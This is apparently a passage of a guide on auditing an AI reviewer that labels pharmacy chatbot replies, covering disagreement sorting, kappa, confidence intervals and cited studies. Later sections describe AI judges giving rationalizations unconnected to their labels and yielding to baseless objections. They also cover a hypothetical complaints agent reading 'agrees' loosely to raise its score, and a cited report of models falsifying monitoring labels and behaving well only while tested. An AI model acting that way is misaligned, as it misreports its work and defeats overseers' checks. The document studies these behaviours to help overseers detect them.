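The difference can be large. In the invented counts from the earlier explanation of kappa, the reviewer alone flagged twelve of the 100 replies, and kappa was 0.46. If all twelve were about packet doses, and the pharmacy sets them aside because the rule hadn't settled them, the two sides agree on 86 of the remaining 88 replies and kappa rises to about 0.88. A manager who relied on the 0.46 might replace a reviewer that had applied the settled parts of the rule well.

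Cecil and Freedman faced this problem when they applied their method to MedExpert, another team's collection of labelled medical answers. Their medical experts found errors in 78% of the passages that MedExpert's annotators had passed but the AI judge had flagged. Some errors could have caused harm, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a test during pregnancy. Others were minor or arguably not medical, such as a claim about the stirrups used during the procedure. The MedExpert team may never have intended to count such claims. Cecil and Freedman used a broader idea of factual error and different instructions, so they warn against treating the 78% as an audit of MedExpert's labels.

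When a rule changes partway through a project, labels from before and after the change shouldn't be combined into one score. Im's two annotators agreed on 65% of the conversations when they first judged whether the AI agent had followed company policy. They then met and settled on a clearer criterion, under which a conversation complied if it ended in a state the policy allowed, even if the agent had made and corrected a mistake along the way. Each annotator independently judged all 120 conversations again, so each round of labels followed a single standard. Agreement rose to 74%, but kappa was still only 0.31, partly because both had become more inclined to answer "compliant".

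The pharmacy can do the same by storing the date and the rulebook version with every label. To train the reviewer on the May replies, it should relabel them under the June precedent, because the reviewer will have to apply that precedent from now on. It should also keep the May labels in the record beside the new ones. To judge how well the reviewer worked in May, the pharmacy would use the old labels and the old rulebook, and leave packet doses out of the error count.

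A ruling may also explain what the rulebook already required. If a later page of the May rulebook had plainly exempted printed doses, the May flags would have been errors when the reviewer made them, and the June ruling would only have confirmed that. To tell whether a ruling does this or makes a new choice, the overseer can apply the reasonableness standard to the May rulebook. Ideally, someone who hasn't seen the ruling would do this, since a boundary can seem obvious once an authority has drawn it.

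## A batch of disagreements sorted step by step

This example's batch and counts are invented. A pharmacy gives its AI reviewer 1,000 chatbot replies and the rule "flag replies that give medical advice". The rulebook doesn't define medical advice, but it includes one example of a reply to flag, which tells a customer to double their blood-pressure tablets, and two of replies to pass, which give the shop's opening hours and the price of a box of sixteen tablets. An overseer labels the same replies without seeing the reviewer's labels.

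| | Overseer: flag | Overseer: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: flag | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| AI: pass | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The two sides agree on 880 replies (88%) and disagree on 120. They would agree on 0.24 × 0.20 + 0.76 × 0.80 = 0.656 of all replies by chance alone, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or about 0.65.

### Sorting the 120

The pharmacy starts by checking that the overseer and the reviewer saw the same evidence. In 18 cases they had not. In one of these, a customer mentioned her kidney disease early in a conversation and later asked whether she could take ibuprofen for a week. The chatbot answered, "Yes, that should be fine." The overseer read the whole conversation and flagged the reply, but the software had sent the reviewer only the last line. When the reviewer gets the full conversations, it flags all 18 replies.

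The pharmacy will hold back flagged replies, so the task is prescriptive and the rulebook is the standard. The overseer and the reviewer now recheck the other 102 replies, which are mixed, unmarked, with new ones. The overseer withdraws 22 flags, including one made late in the day on "Our pharmacist can talk to you about your cough until six" because it named a symptom. The reviewer withdraws 14 flags, including one on a reply about returning an unopened bottle of vitamins, which it passes in four of five fresh sessions.

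In the remaining 66 cases, the reviewer flagged the reply and the overseer passed it. In 26 of them, the chatbot had given a price, such as £2.50 for sixteen ibuprofen tablets. The reviewer flags these replies every time, but a reply that gives a price passes in the rulebook's example, so the reviewer is making a concept error.

The last 40 replies repeat the dose printed on a packet, and the rulebook allows either label. When both sides restate the dispute without the words "medical advice", they agree about what the chatbot said and what customers will probably do. The reviewer thinks a pharmacist should handle every question about amounts, while the overseer thinks customers may as well have what is already printed on the box. They disagree about the purpose of the rule, which its text doesn't specify.

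The price flags and the packet-dose flags might have had the same cause, since a reviewer that flags any drug name with a number would produce both. To test this, the pharmacy adds more price examples to the reviewer's instructions and runs all 66 replies again. The price flags disappear and the packet-dose flags remain. If both had disappeared, the 40 packet doses would have been part of the same error, and the reviewer would have made 80 errors instead of 40.

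| Group | Who flagged | Cases | Still in dispute | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Overseer | 18 | 102 | Repair the software so that the reviewer gets whole conversations |
| Overseer's slips | Overseer | 22 | 80 | Correct the overseer's labels and leave the rule alone |
| Reviewer's slips | AI | 14 | 66 | Correct the labels, and use the most common label from several runs |
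| Concept error about prices | AI | 26 | 40 | Add examples or retrain, then test on new replies about prices |
| Open question about packet doses | AI | 40 | 0, once someone rules | Ask whoever issued the rulebook for a ruling |

Real rules are also unclear about doses. The labelling guide for *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety filters, allows general information about medications but bars information that people could use to treat themselves without consulting a professional. The dose printed on a packet fits both descriptions. A rubric in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) fails replies that contain "any specific dosage recommendation", which might well include a reply that repeats the printed dose. But the clause about tailored advice, which is still in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), seems not to cover the printed dose.

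### From 12% to 4%

If the pharmacy counts every disagreement as the reviewer's error, the error rate is 120 in 1,000, or 12%. Sorting the disagreements shows that the reviewer made 40 errors (14 slips and 26 labels from the concept error), or 4%. One ruling will settle another 40 cases. The overseer made 22 errors, which were counted as the reviewer's in the 12% rate.

The 4% describes the reviewer and leaves out the 18 replies it passed after seeing half a conversation. Those replies would have reached customers too, so for the service customers receive, the figure is 58 wrong labels, or 5.8%. The 4% also sounds small partly because most replies are easy to pass. Of the 200 flags the reviewer raised on matters other than packet doses, 40, or one in five, were mistaken.

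Sorting disagreements also misses errors that both sides made. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels products for online shops, an expert checked 400 labels on which the automatic pipeline agreed with the majority of a panel of language models. The expert overturned 12 (3%), none of them among the 100 on which the panel was unanimous. At a 3% rate, the pharmacy's 880 agreements would include about 26 more errors. Product labels may be a poor guide to medical advice, but the 4% figure is probably too low.

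Researchers who use AI to label text have often treated a person's label as the truth, which produces figures like the 12%. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared 13 language models with three human coders on 14 political science classification tasks. On the seven tasks where the coders agreed most, their average alpha with one another was 0.61, and all models but the oldest had an alpha with the coders between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, the coders' average was 0.28, and the same models' alphas with them were between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also disagreed with one another much more on the texts that the coders disagreed about.

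The three coders, who also wrote the paper, deliberately did no training and didn't discuss difficult cases. A practised team might have agreed with one another more than the models agreed with them. Still, the results show that a mismatch with one person's label is weak evidence that the model is wrong.

Nakamura and colleagues also suggest counting cases with no settled label both ways when reporting results. Suppose the pharmacy wants to know what share of its replies give medical advice. The overseer and the reviewer now agree on 178 flags, the original 160 and the 18 that the reviewer added after reading the full conversations. If none of the 40 packet doses is advice, the share is 17.8%, and if all of them are, it is 21.8%. Noyan instead excluded disputes that were too ambiguous to decide. Doing so here would give the pharmacy a single figure, 178 in 960 or 18.5%, but wouldn't show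 how much a ruling on the packet doses could change it.

Nakamura and colleagues recommend treating a case as ambiguous when in doubt. Including a clear case by mistake only widens the range, but leaving out an ambiguous one can make it too narrow.

### Auditing thirty of the 120

Suppose the pharmacy has time to sort only 30 of the 120 disagreements. It draws them at random and finds that 10 are the reviewer's errors, which is one third. A 95% interval shows how far the true share might be from that. One version, the Wilson interval, uses the share found (p), the number of cases (n) and a constant (z = 1.96 for 95%):

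(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 1/3 and n = 30, the interval runs from about 19% to 51%. The reviewer could have made from 23 to 61 errors among the 120 disagreements, for an error rate of 2.3% to 6.1% across the batch. The audit would justify rejecting the 12% figure, but the pharmacy still wouldn't know whether the reviewer was responsible for a fifth of the disagreements or half. Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many cases, which here means reading all 120.

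Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small samples. The more common formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), tends to give intervals that are too narrow. In their simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 cases. For the pharmacy's audit it gives 16% to 50%, which is close to the Wilson result. But if the audit had found no errors by the reviewer, the common formula would have given 0% to 0%, wrongly ruling out any errors. The Wilson interval would have been 0% to 11%, or up to 13 errors among the 120.

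Because the 30 cases are a quarter of a fixed batch, the range for this batch alone is slightly narrower, roughly 21% to 49%. The wider range is better for predicting later batches, but using it that way assumes they will resemble this one. If the shop holds a sale and twice as many customers ask about prices, the price errors may double too.

### The same checks in the wrong order

Suppose that, before anyone takes a second look, a manager reads the 40 replies that only the overseer flagged. Twenty-two name a symptom, so the manager decides the rule has a gap and adds "Also flag any reply that names a symptom." Suppose also that 90 of the 720 replies both sides passed name a symptom, usually to direct a customer to the pharmacist, and that no other disputed reply names one.

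If both sides apply the new rule perfectly, the pharmacy will hold back 112 harmless replies (the 22 plus the 90). But disagreements will fall from 120 to 98 and kappa will rise from 0.65 to 0.78, so the manager would probably think the amendment had worked. If the steps had been followed in the right order, the overseer would have withdrawn the 22 flags and nobody would have proposed the amendment.

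*Rubricon* (2026) tested a way of adding criteria to a scoring rubric, in which one language model looked for flaws in a reply by comparing it with an expert's answer, and another turned those flaws into new criteria. The new criteria tended to require the expert's particular choices, so they risked penalising other correct answers. A pharmacy that amends its rule to fit one overseer's labels runs the same risk, even if none of those labels is a slip.

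In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) had language models rewrite guidelines for labelling diseases and other terms in medical abstracts. Each rewrite addressed the most common kind of mismatch with a set of reference labels. On 100 other documents, the rewrites typically raised F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false labels, by only 0.01 to 0.03. In one run, the first rewrite reduced one kind of missed label from seven cases to one, but the rewriting also introduced new false labels. The method takes the reference labels as correct, so an error in them could end up in the guidelines.

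The pharmacy would make a different mistake if it compared the reviewer's labels with the rulebook before checking the evidence and taking a second look. It would count 58 concept errors instead of 26, because the 18 labels based on half a conversation and the 14 slips also go against the rule. If it then retrained the reviewer on all 58, still without the missing parts of the conversations, the reviewer might learn to flag "Yes, that should be fine" even when a customer had asked about a delivery time. But some changes of order are harmless. The counts would have been the same if the reviewer had taken its second look before the overseer did.

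*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends that researchers follow a similar order, first correcting or flagging faulty labels, then revising the instructions, then running the labelling again. After a ruling on packet doses, the pharmacy would also need to find older labels that no longer fit. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a content moderation system that finds cases a policy change might affect by searching for keywords and for texts with similar meanings. Moderators then update those cases. If relabelling everything is impractical, the pharmacy could follow *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring speakers' attributes from text, which selected about twice as many disagreements as agreements for relabelling.

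The pharmacy should not use these 1,000 replies to test whether its repairs worked, because it chose the repairs to fit them. In the methodological guide's teaching example, revising the instructions raised alpha from 0.222 to 0.894 on a sample of ten conversations. The guide warns that scores on cases used for revision are too optimistic, and recommends setting aside 20–30% of the labelled cases for a final test.

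The same caution applies to an experiment in which Nakamura and colleagues clarified the instructions for one of their tasks. The three coders' agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, but they had written the new instructions themselves and were relabelling the same texts. Two of the smaller models did worse with the longer instructions. The pharmacy therefore needs a fresh batch to test both whether the ruling on packet doses reduced disagreement and whether its reviewer can follow the longer rulebook.

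## Errors these checks miss

The pharmacy's reviewer could do well on a fresh batch and still make errors. Some errors never cause a disagreement, so nobody looks at them. The checks miss others because part of the procedure relies on the reviewer's own account of its labels.

### A sound reason that did not produce the label

A language model can write a convincing reason that had no influence on its label. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls this "rationalization bias" when AI judges do it systematically.

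In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six older models pick the better of two replies and explain the choice. The researchers attached a note dating one reply to 1950 and the other to 2025, then swapped the notes. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first reply 30 percentage points more often when that reply had the newer date, but its explanations never mentioned dates. On creative writing, the same swap moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, and its explanations never mentioned dates either. For two open models, about half of the explanations on factual questions mentioned the dates, but the dates still moved these models' choices by more than 30 points.

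Models that reason in writing before they answer reveal more, but mostly in the reasoning rather than the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested whether openly available reasoning models acknowledged hints. A keyword search found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the reasoning text but only 28.6% of the answers. Keywords are a crude measure, since a model may mention a hint only to dismiss it. But an overseer who can see the reviewer's reasoning should read it too.

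These results weaken the step in which the reviewer rereads its own reason among reasons for the opposite label, because the reviewer will probably accept a sound reason again even if it didn't produce the label.

Changing the case is a better test. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI investigator look for odd behaviour in other models, guess the cause and edit the prompt to check. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short program, saying that a function called with 10 and 2 returned values from 2 to 9 when it returned 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when the inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed them "a" and "b". The researchers counted an edit as changing a behaviour only if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points. They treated the investigator's written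 explanations as unproven, because many were probably partly wrong, however convincing they sounded.

The researchers also gave a separate model three tools for reading the target model's internal activity, but none helped it predict what an edit would do. So an overseer can currently learn more by editing cases than by examining the reviewer's internal activity.

The overseer should also edit details that the reviewer's reason doesn't mention. Suppose the reviewer flags a reply that gives the packet dose to a customer who writes in broken English, and explains that the reply states an amount. Deleting the amount removes the flag, so the reason seems correct. But putting the customer's question into fluent English might remove the flag too. The flag would then have two causes, and testing only the stated reason would miss the second. When the pharmacy rewords cases, it should also vary details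 about the customer, such as fluency and age.

A reviewer may also pay too little attention to the rule. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested a small, older model that judged health replies against criteria written by clinicians. When the researchers replaced a reply meant to satisfy the criterion with one meant to violate it, the verdict reversed in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they kept the reply and reversed the criterion, the verdict reversed in 16.8% of cases for one set of replies and 32.2% for another. Another small model wrote the altered texts, so some of the failures may come from its mistakes, and a stronger judge would probably do better. The pharmacy could still use this test by giving its reviewer a rule with the opposite meaning. If the labels stay the same, the reviewer isn't following the rule, even if its labels are consistent.

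### Giving way when challenged

Many models withdraw a label in response to an objection that contains no new information, so an overseer may mistake the withdrawal for proof that the label was wrong.

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged 14 models' answers with objections such as "That's completely false" and "You're not qualified to advise on this." The models kept their original claim in 65% of 32,340 replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. The share dropped ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model. Apologies were a poor sign that a model had changed its claim, because 59% of the replies that apologised kept it.

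The study doesn't separate correct answers from incorrect ones, so dropping a claim was sometimes the right response. It cites a 2024 study by Laban and colleagues that measured the harm more directly. Models in that study reversed their answers about 46% of the time when someone asked "Are you sure?", and their accuracy fell by 17% on average.

Suppose the pharmacy's reviewer has 90 disputed flags, of which 30 are wrong and 60 are sound. When the overseer objects, the reviewer withdraws 12 of the wrong flags (40%) and 18 of the sound ones (30%). Of the 30 withdrawn flags, 12 (40%) are wrong, compared with a third of all the disputed flags. A withdrawal is therefore only weak evidence that a flag was wrong. If a reviewer almost never withdraws a flag, its refusal to withdraw one is weak evidence that the flag is right.

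The pharmacy can find these rates by objecting, in the same words, to some labels that nobody disputes. If the reviewer withdraws those labels nearly as often as the disputed ones, the overseer should ignore its withdrawals. Checks that repeat or reword cases avoid this problem because they compare the reviewer's labels without asking it to defend them. If the reviewer's explanations and its labels on edited cases suggest different boundaries, the overseer should go by the labels.

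### Judges that agree on the wrong answer

A panel of AI judges may agree because its members have similar training, or because detailed instructions push them all the same way.

Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four models to sort conditions taken from rules into those a program can check without interpretation, such as whether a company keeps its logs for 24 months, and those that need judgment, such as whether a disclosure is adequate. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, with kappas of 0.92 to 0.99. On regulatory text, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. At least one model disagreed with the others on 65% of the conditions from the EU's AI Act and 52% of those from FINRA, which regulates American brokers.

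Rhodes then gave the models much fuller instructions, with a decision procedure and worked examples. The share of contested conditions fell by 30.9 percentage points on the AI Act and 19.6 points on the FINRA text. But the models' shared answer was correct on only 57.7% of the 71 conditions that the new instructions had made unanimous, compared with 88.8% of those on which the models had agreed without the fuller instructions. An overseer who tracked only agreement would have missed these errors and considered the new instructions a success.

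The instructions slightly raised the panel's accuracy on the 71 hard conditions, where its majority had been right only 49.3% of the time before. Rhodes describes them as moving the panel "toward each other and away from the answer", and the second half of that is too strong. Still, always answering "a program can check this" would have scored 74.6%. In all but one of its 30 errors, the panel called a condition a matter of judgment when a program could have checked it. The instructions seem to have made the models more cautious together without making them much better at the task.

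The choice of worked examples affected the results more than it should have. When given eight different but equally correct examples, the panel was unanimous on a partly different set of conditions and was right on 75.9% of those. On the rules for an AI agent handling credit, the fuller instructions did not reduce disagreement. All four models leaned towards classifying those rules as checkable by a program, perhaps because the rules mention fields with names like "customer_consent_logged". A program can read that field, but if the agent fills it in, the program is checking only the agent's own report of what it did.

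One weakness of these accuracy figures is that a language model supplied most of the "correct" answers for the regulatory text. Rhodes found that agreement with an AI reference judge was poor evidence about which conditions a program could check, because the judge may make the same errors as the panel. A person sorted 53 of the FINRA rules, and the four models disagreed about those to a similar extent, so their disagreement is better established than their accuracy. The four models are also no longer new, although Rhodes added a later reasoning model that was even more likely to classify a rule as one a program could check.

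The pharmacy has to look for shared errors among the labels everyone agrees on. If 3% of those labels are wrong, a random sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. Pharmacists should read the sampled replies without knowing what the panel decided. A program can check any mechanical part of a rule. For example, it could compare the dose in a reply with the dose in the product database to settle whether the reply repeats the packet, but this would not settle whether the reply is advice.

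### An open question settled in silence

The rulebook may leave a question open, and the AI may answer it without telling anyone. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) calls this ambiguity collapse, in which a model settles on one of several legitimate interpretations of a term and bypasses the discussion through which people would normally decide. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its whole library catalogue to comply with a law against books that depict "sex acts".

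People settle vague terms all the time too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see three differences. A model applies its choice on a much larger scale, users tend to treat its answer as final, and there is usually no identifiable author or procedure through which to appeal. They list nine risks, of which five bear most directly on AI review:

| Risk | What happens | How it might look at the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
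| Displaced authority | The power to settle a meaning passes from accountable people to whoever designed the model | The reviewer's developer in effect decides whether customers can read packet doses |
| Narrowing | Other interpretations and borderline cases drop out of view | A manager sees "medical advice: yes" and never learns that "no" was possible |
| Smuggled values | The model's own priorities replace the user's and look neutral | A preference for avoiding lawsuits appears as a fact about the reply |
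| Lock-in | People reuse the output until its interpretation becomes the default | The labels train the next chatbot, which stops repeating packet doses |
| Monoculture | Different models settle the term in the same way | Every pharmacy with a similar reviewer ends up with one boundary that none of them chose |

The paper offers examples and arguments, so an overseer can't use it to estimate how often any of this happens. It also accepts that a model must often choose one interpretation in order to be useful, and that the choice is a problem only when it leads to one of these harms.

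The checks miss an AI's unstated choice about what a concept covers when the overseer happens to make the same choice. If both flag every packet dose, kappa is high and nobody asks whether the rulebook covers packet doses. A manager who thinks it doesn't may learn from a customer months later that they were being flagged.

The reviewer should therefore declare an alternative reading before acting on it, which could be as short as: "The rule doesn't say whether packet doses count. I would treat them as medical advice." Someone with authority can then rule on it or choose what to do in the meantime, such as sending the reply with a link to the leaflet. If the reviewer acts first, the pharmacy holds back replies under a policy it never adopted, and the reading may already be in the training data by the time someone notices. Declaring early also commits the reviewer to one reading before it has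 seen which cases that reading will decide.

A rule may still be unclear even if the model declares no choices. Rhodes's models were poor at recognising which regulatory conditions needed judgment, and two of them changed 33% and 44% of their borderline answers after rewording that kept the meaning. The pharmacy can look for undeclared choices by running a sample of agreed labels twice, with instructions to read the rule narrowly the first time and broadly the second. Any label that changes is a reason to check the rulebook.

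### A reading that suits the AI

Suppose the pharmacy also has an AI agent that handles complaints and whose score depends on how many it closes. Its rule is to close a complaint once the customer agrees. A customer answers "OK, I suppose", and the agent closes the complaint. This is a possible reading of "agrees", and the agent may apply it every time.

To test whether the reading is self-serving, the overseer keeps the customer's words the same and changes the outcome they lead to. In the second version, the agent asks, "Shall I reopen your complaint and pass it to a pharmacist?" and the customer again answers, "OK, I suppose." If the agent now requires a clearer yes, it is using a looser standard of agreement when agreement helps its score. One pair of cases could differ by chance, so the overseer might run twenty pairs. Suppose the agent accepts the answer as agreement in 18 of the closing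 cases and 6 of the reopening ones. The rulebook may explain the difference, for example by requiring explicit consent before a pharmacist sees a customer's details. Otherwise, the agent is not applying a single definition of agreement that it could defend.

There is much less evidence about self-serving readings of rules than about other biases in AI judges. Marioriyad and colleagues used the same kind of swap with notes about who had written each reply. The judges tended to rank replies marked as an expert's highest, then a person's, then a language model's, and their reasons almost never mentioned the notes. This bias ran against language models, but the researchers also cite studies in which models favoured text they had generated themselves, so a test that varies only the author notes could miss a preference for a familiar style. A pharmacy that uses one model both to write and to review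 replies should include the model's own replies in the test, alongside replies that someone else wrote with the same content.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* presents case studies in which frontier models sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used to monitor AI. A falsified label isn't a concept error, because the model may know which label is correct. A model capable of falsifying labels might also recognise the paired cases as a test and treat them evenly until the test ends. The overseer should therefore take the pairs from real work where possible.

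An agent can apply a reading even-handedly and still benefit from it. If nearly every complaint ends with a question about closing it, an agent that counts a weak yes as agreement in every case will gain far more often than it loses. The swap won't detect this, but the pharmacy can ask the agent how it reads "agrees" before telling it what its score depends on. Overseers can also have a stake, so a manager who wants fewer blocked replies should take the same test.

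### An overseer who may know less than the AI

All of these remedies assume that a competent person will eventually look at the case. Even experts often disagree about some concepts, such as what makes a research proposal promising, and an AI might come to judge these cases better than they do.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied this in *TASTE*, using AI safety research proposals written by a language model. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores. The finished test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and rated one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores favoured that researcher's preferred proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, favoured it 60% of the time. The other models scored as low as about 41%, and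 none of them was clearly different from chance.

Part of the models' difficulty looks like ordinary error. Reversing the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, though no sensible idea of a good proposal depends on order. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite an instruction in the rubric not to focus on this. On the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question, models did 17 points better when the researchers removed the question.

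The 77% measures agreement, so it doesn't show that the experts were right, and it comes from pairs chosen for being clear. Across all the scores the researchers gave before discussion, they agreed 53% of the time, about what coin tosses would produce. Baig and colleagues report that discussion and a filter for strong confidence together raised this to 68%. But confident judgments had already agreed 59% of the time before discussion, and agreement across all judgments fell slightly afterwards, to 49%. Discussion seems to have helped only where people ended up sure of their view. An overseer who is unsure after discussing a case should record that and not send the correction into training.

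The researchers also worked quickly, with 90 minutes for fifteen proposals, or six minutes each, before the discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had the resources to give a considered opinion. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so a score somewhat below 50% may be due to chance rather than a consistent preference for different proposals.

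An AI that disagrees with these experts doesn't necessarily have the worse judgment. To find out whose judgment is better, someone would have to carry out some of the disputed proposals and compare the results with each side's predictions.

### When an AI's unfamiliar concept might be better

An idea's strangeness is not evidence that it is good. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with papers that people published in 2026. Experts reviewed proposals without knowing which came from an AI. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which suggests that most were weak rather than ahead of their time. But experts can mark down an idea because it is unfamiliar, so the reviews can't rule out that a few were ahead of their time.

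Better evidence would be an outcome that both sides accept and that neither side's concept defines. Suppose the reviewer puts 100 of 400 packet-dose replies into a group that the pharmacists don't recognise. The next day, the pharmacy asks all 400 customers how many tablets they took and finds that 20 exceeded the packet dose. A random group of 100 would contain about five of those customers. The pharmacists' choice of the 100 riskiest replies contains six, and the reviewer's group contains fifteen. If a second batch gives a similar result, the reviewer has found something useful that the pharmacists missed.

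The AI might still have grouped the replies by the wrong thing, such as whether the customer was in a hurry. Hurried customers would make mistakes whatever the chatbot wrote. But suppose the pharmacists notice that the replies in the group give the number of tablets before the time to wait between doses. They could put the waiting time first in a random half of the next such replies and see whether fewer of those customers exceed the dose. If fewer do, the order of the information matters, and the pharmacy has learned a new concept of a risky reply.

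People should also be able to learn the concept well enough to predict how the reviewer will label new cases. Karvonen and colleagues use a similar standard for explanations, judging them by whether they help someone predict the effect of an edit. If the reviewer's group keeps predicting mistakes but nobody can work out what its members share, the pharmacy could use it to flag replies for a pharmacist. But it would make a poor rule, because staff couldn't check individual labels and customers couldn't dispute them.

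Even if a concept passes all these tests, the reviewer isn't entitled to use it in place of the rulebook's. The reviewer should propose the new concept, but labels based on it that conflict with the existing rule remain errors until the pharmacy changes that rule.
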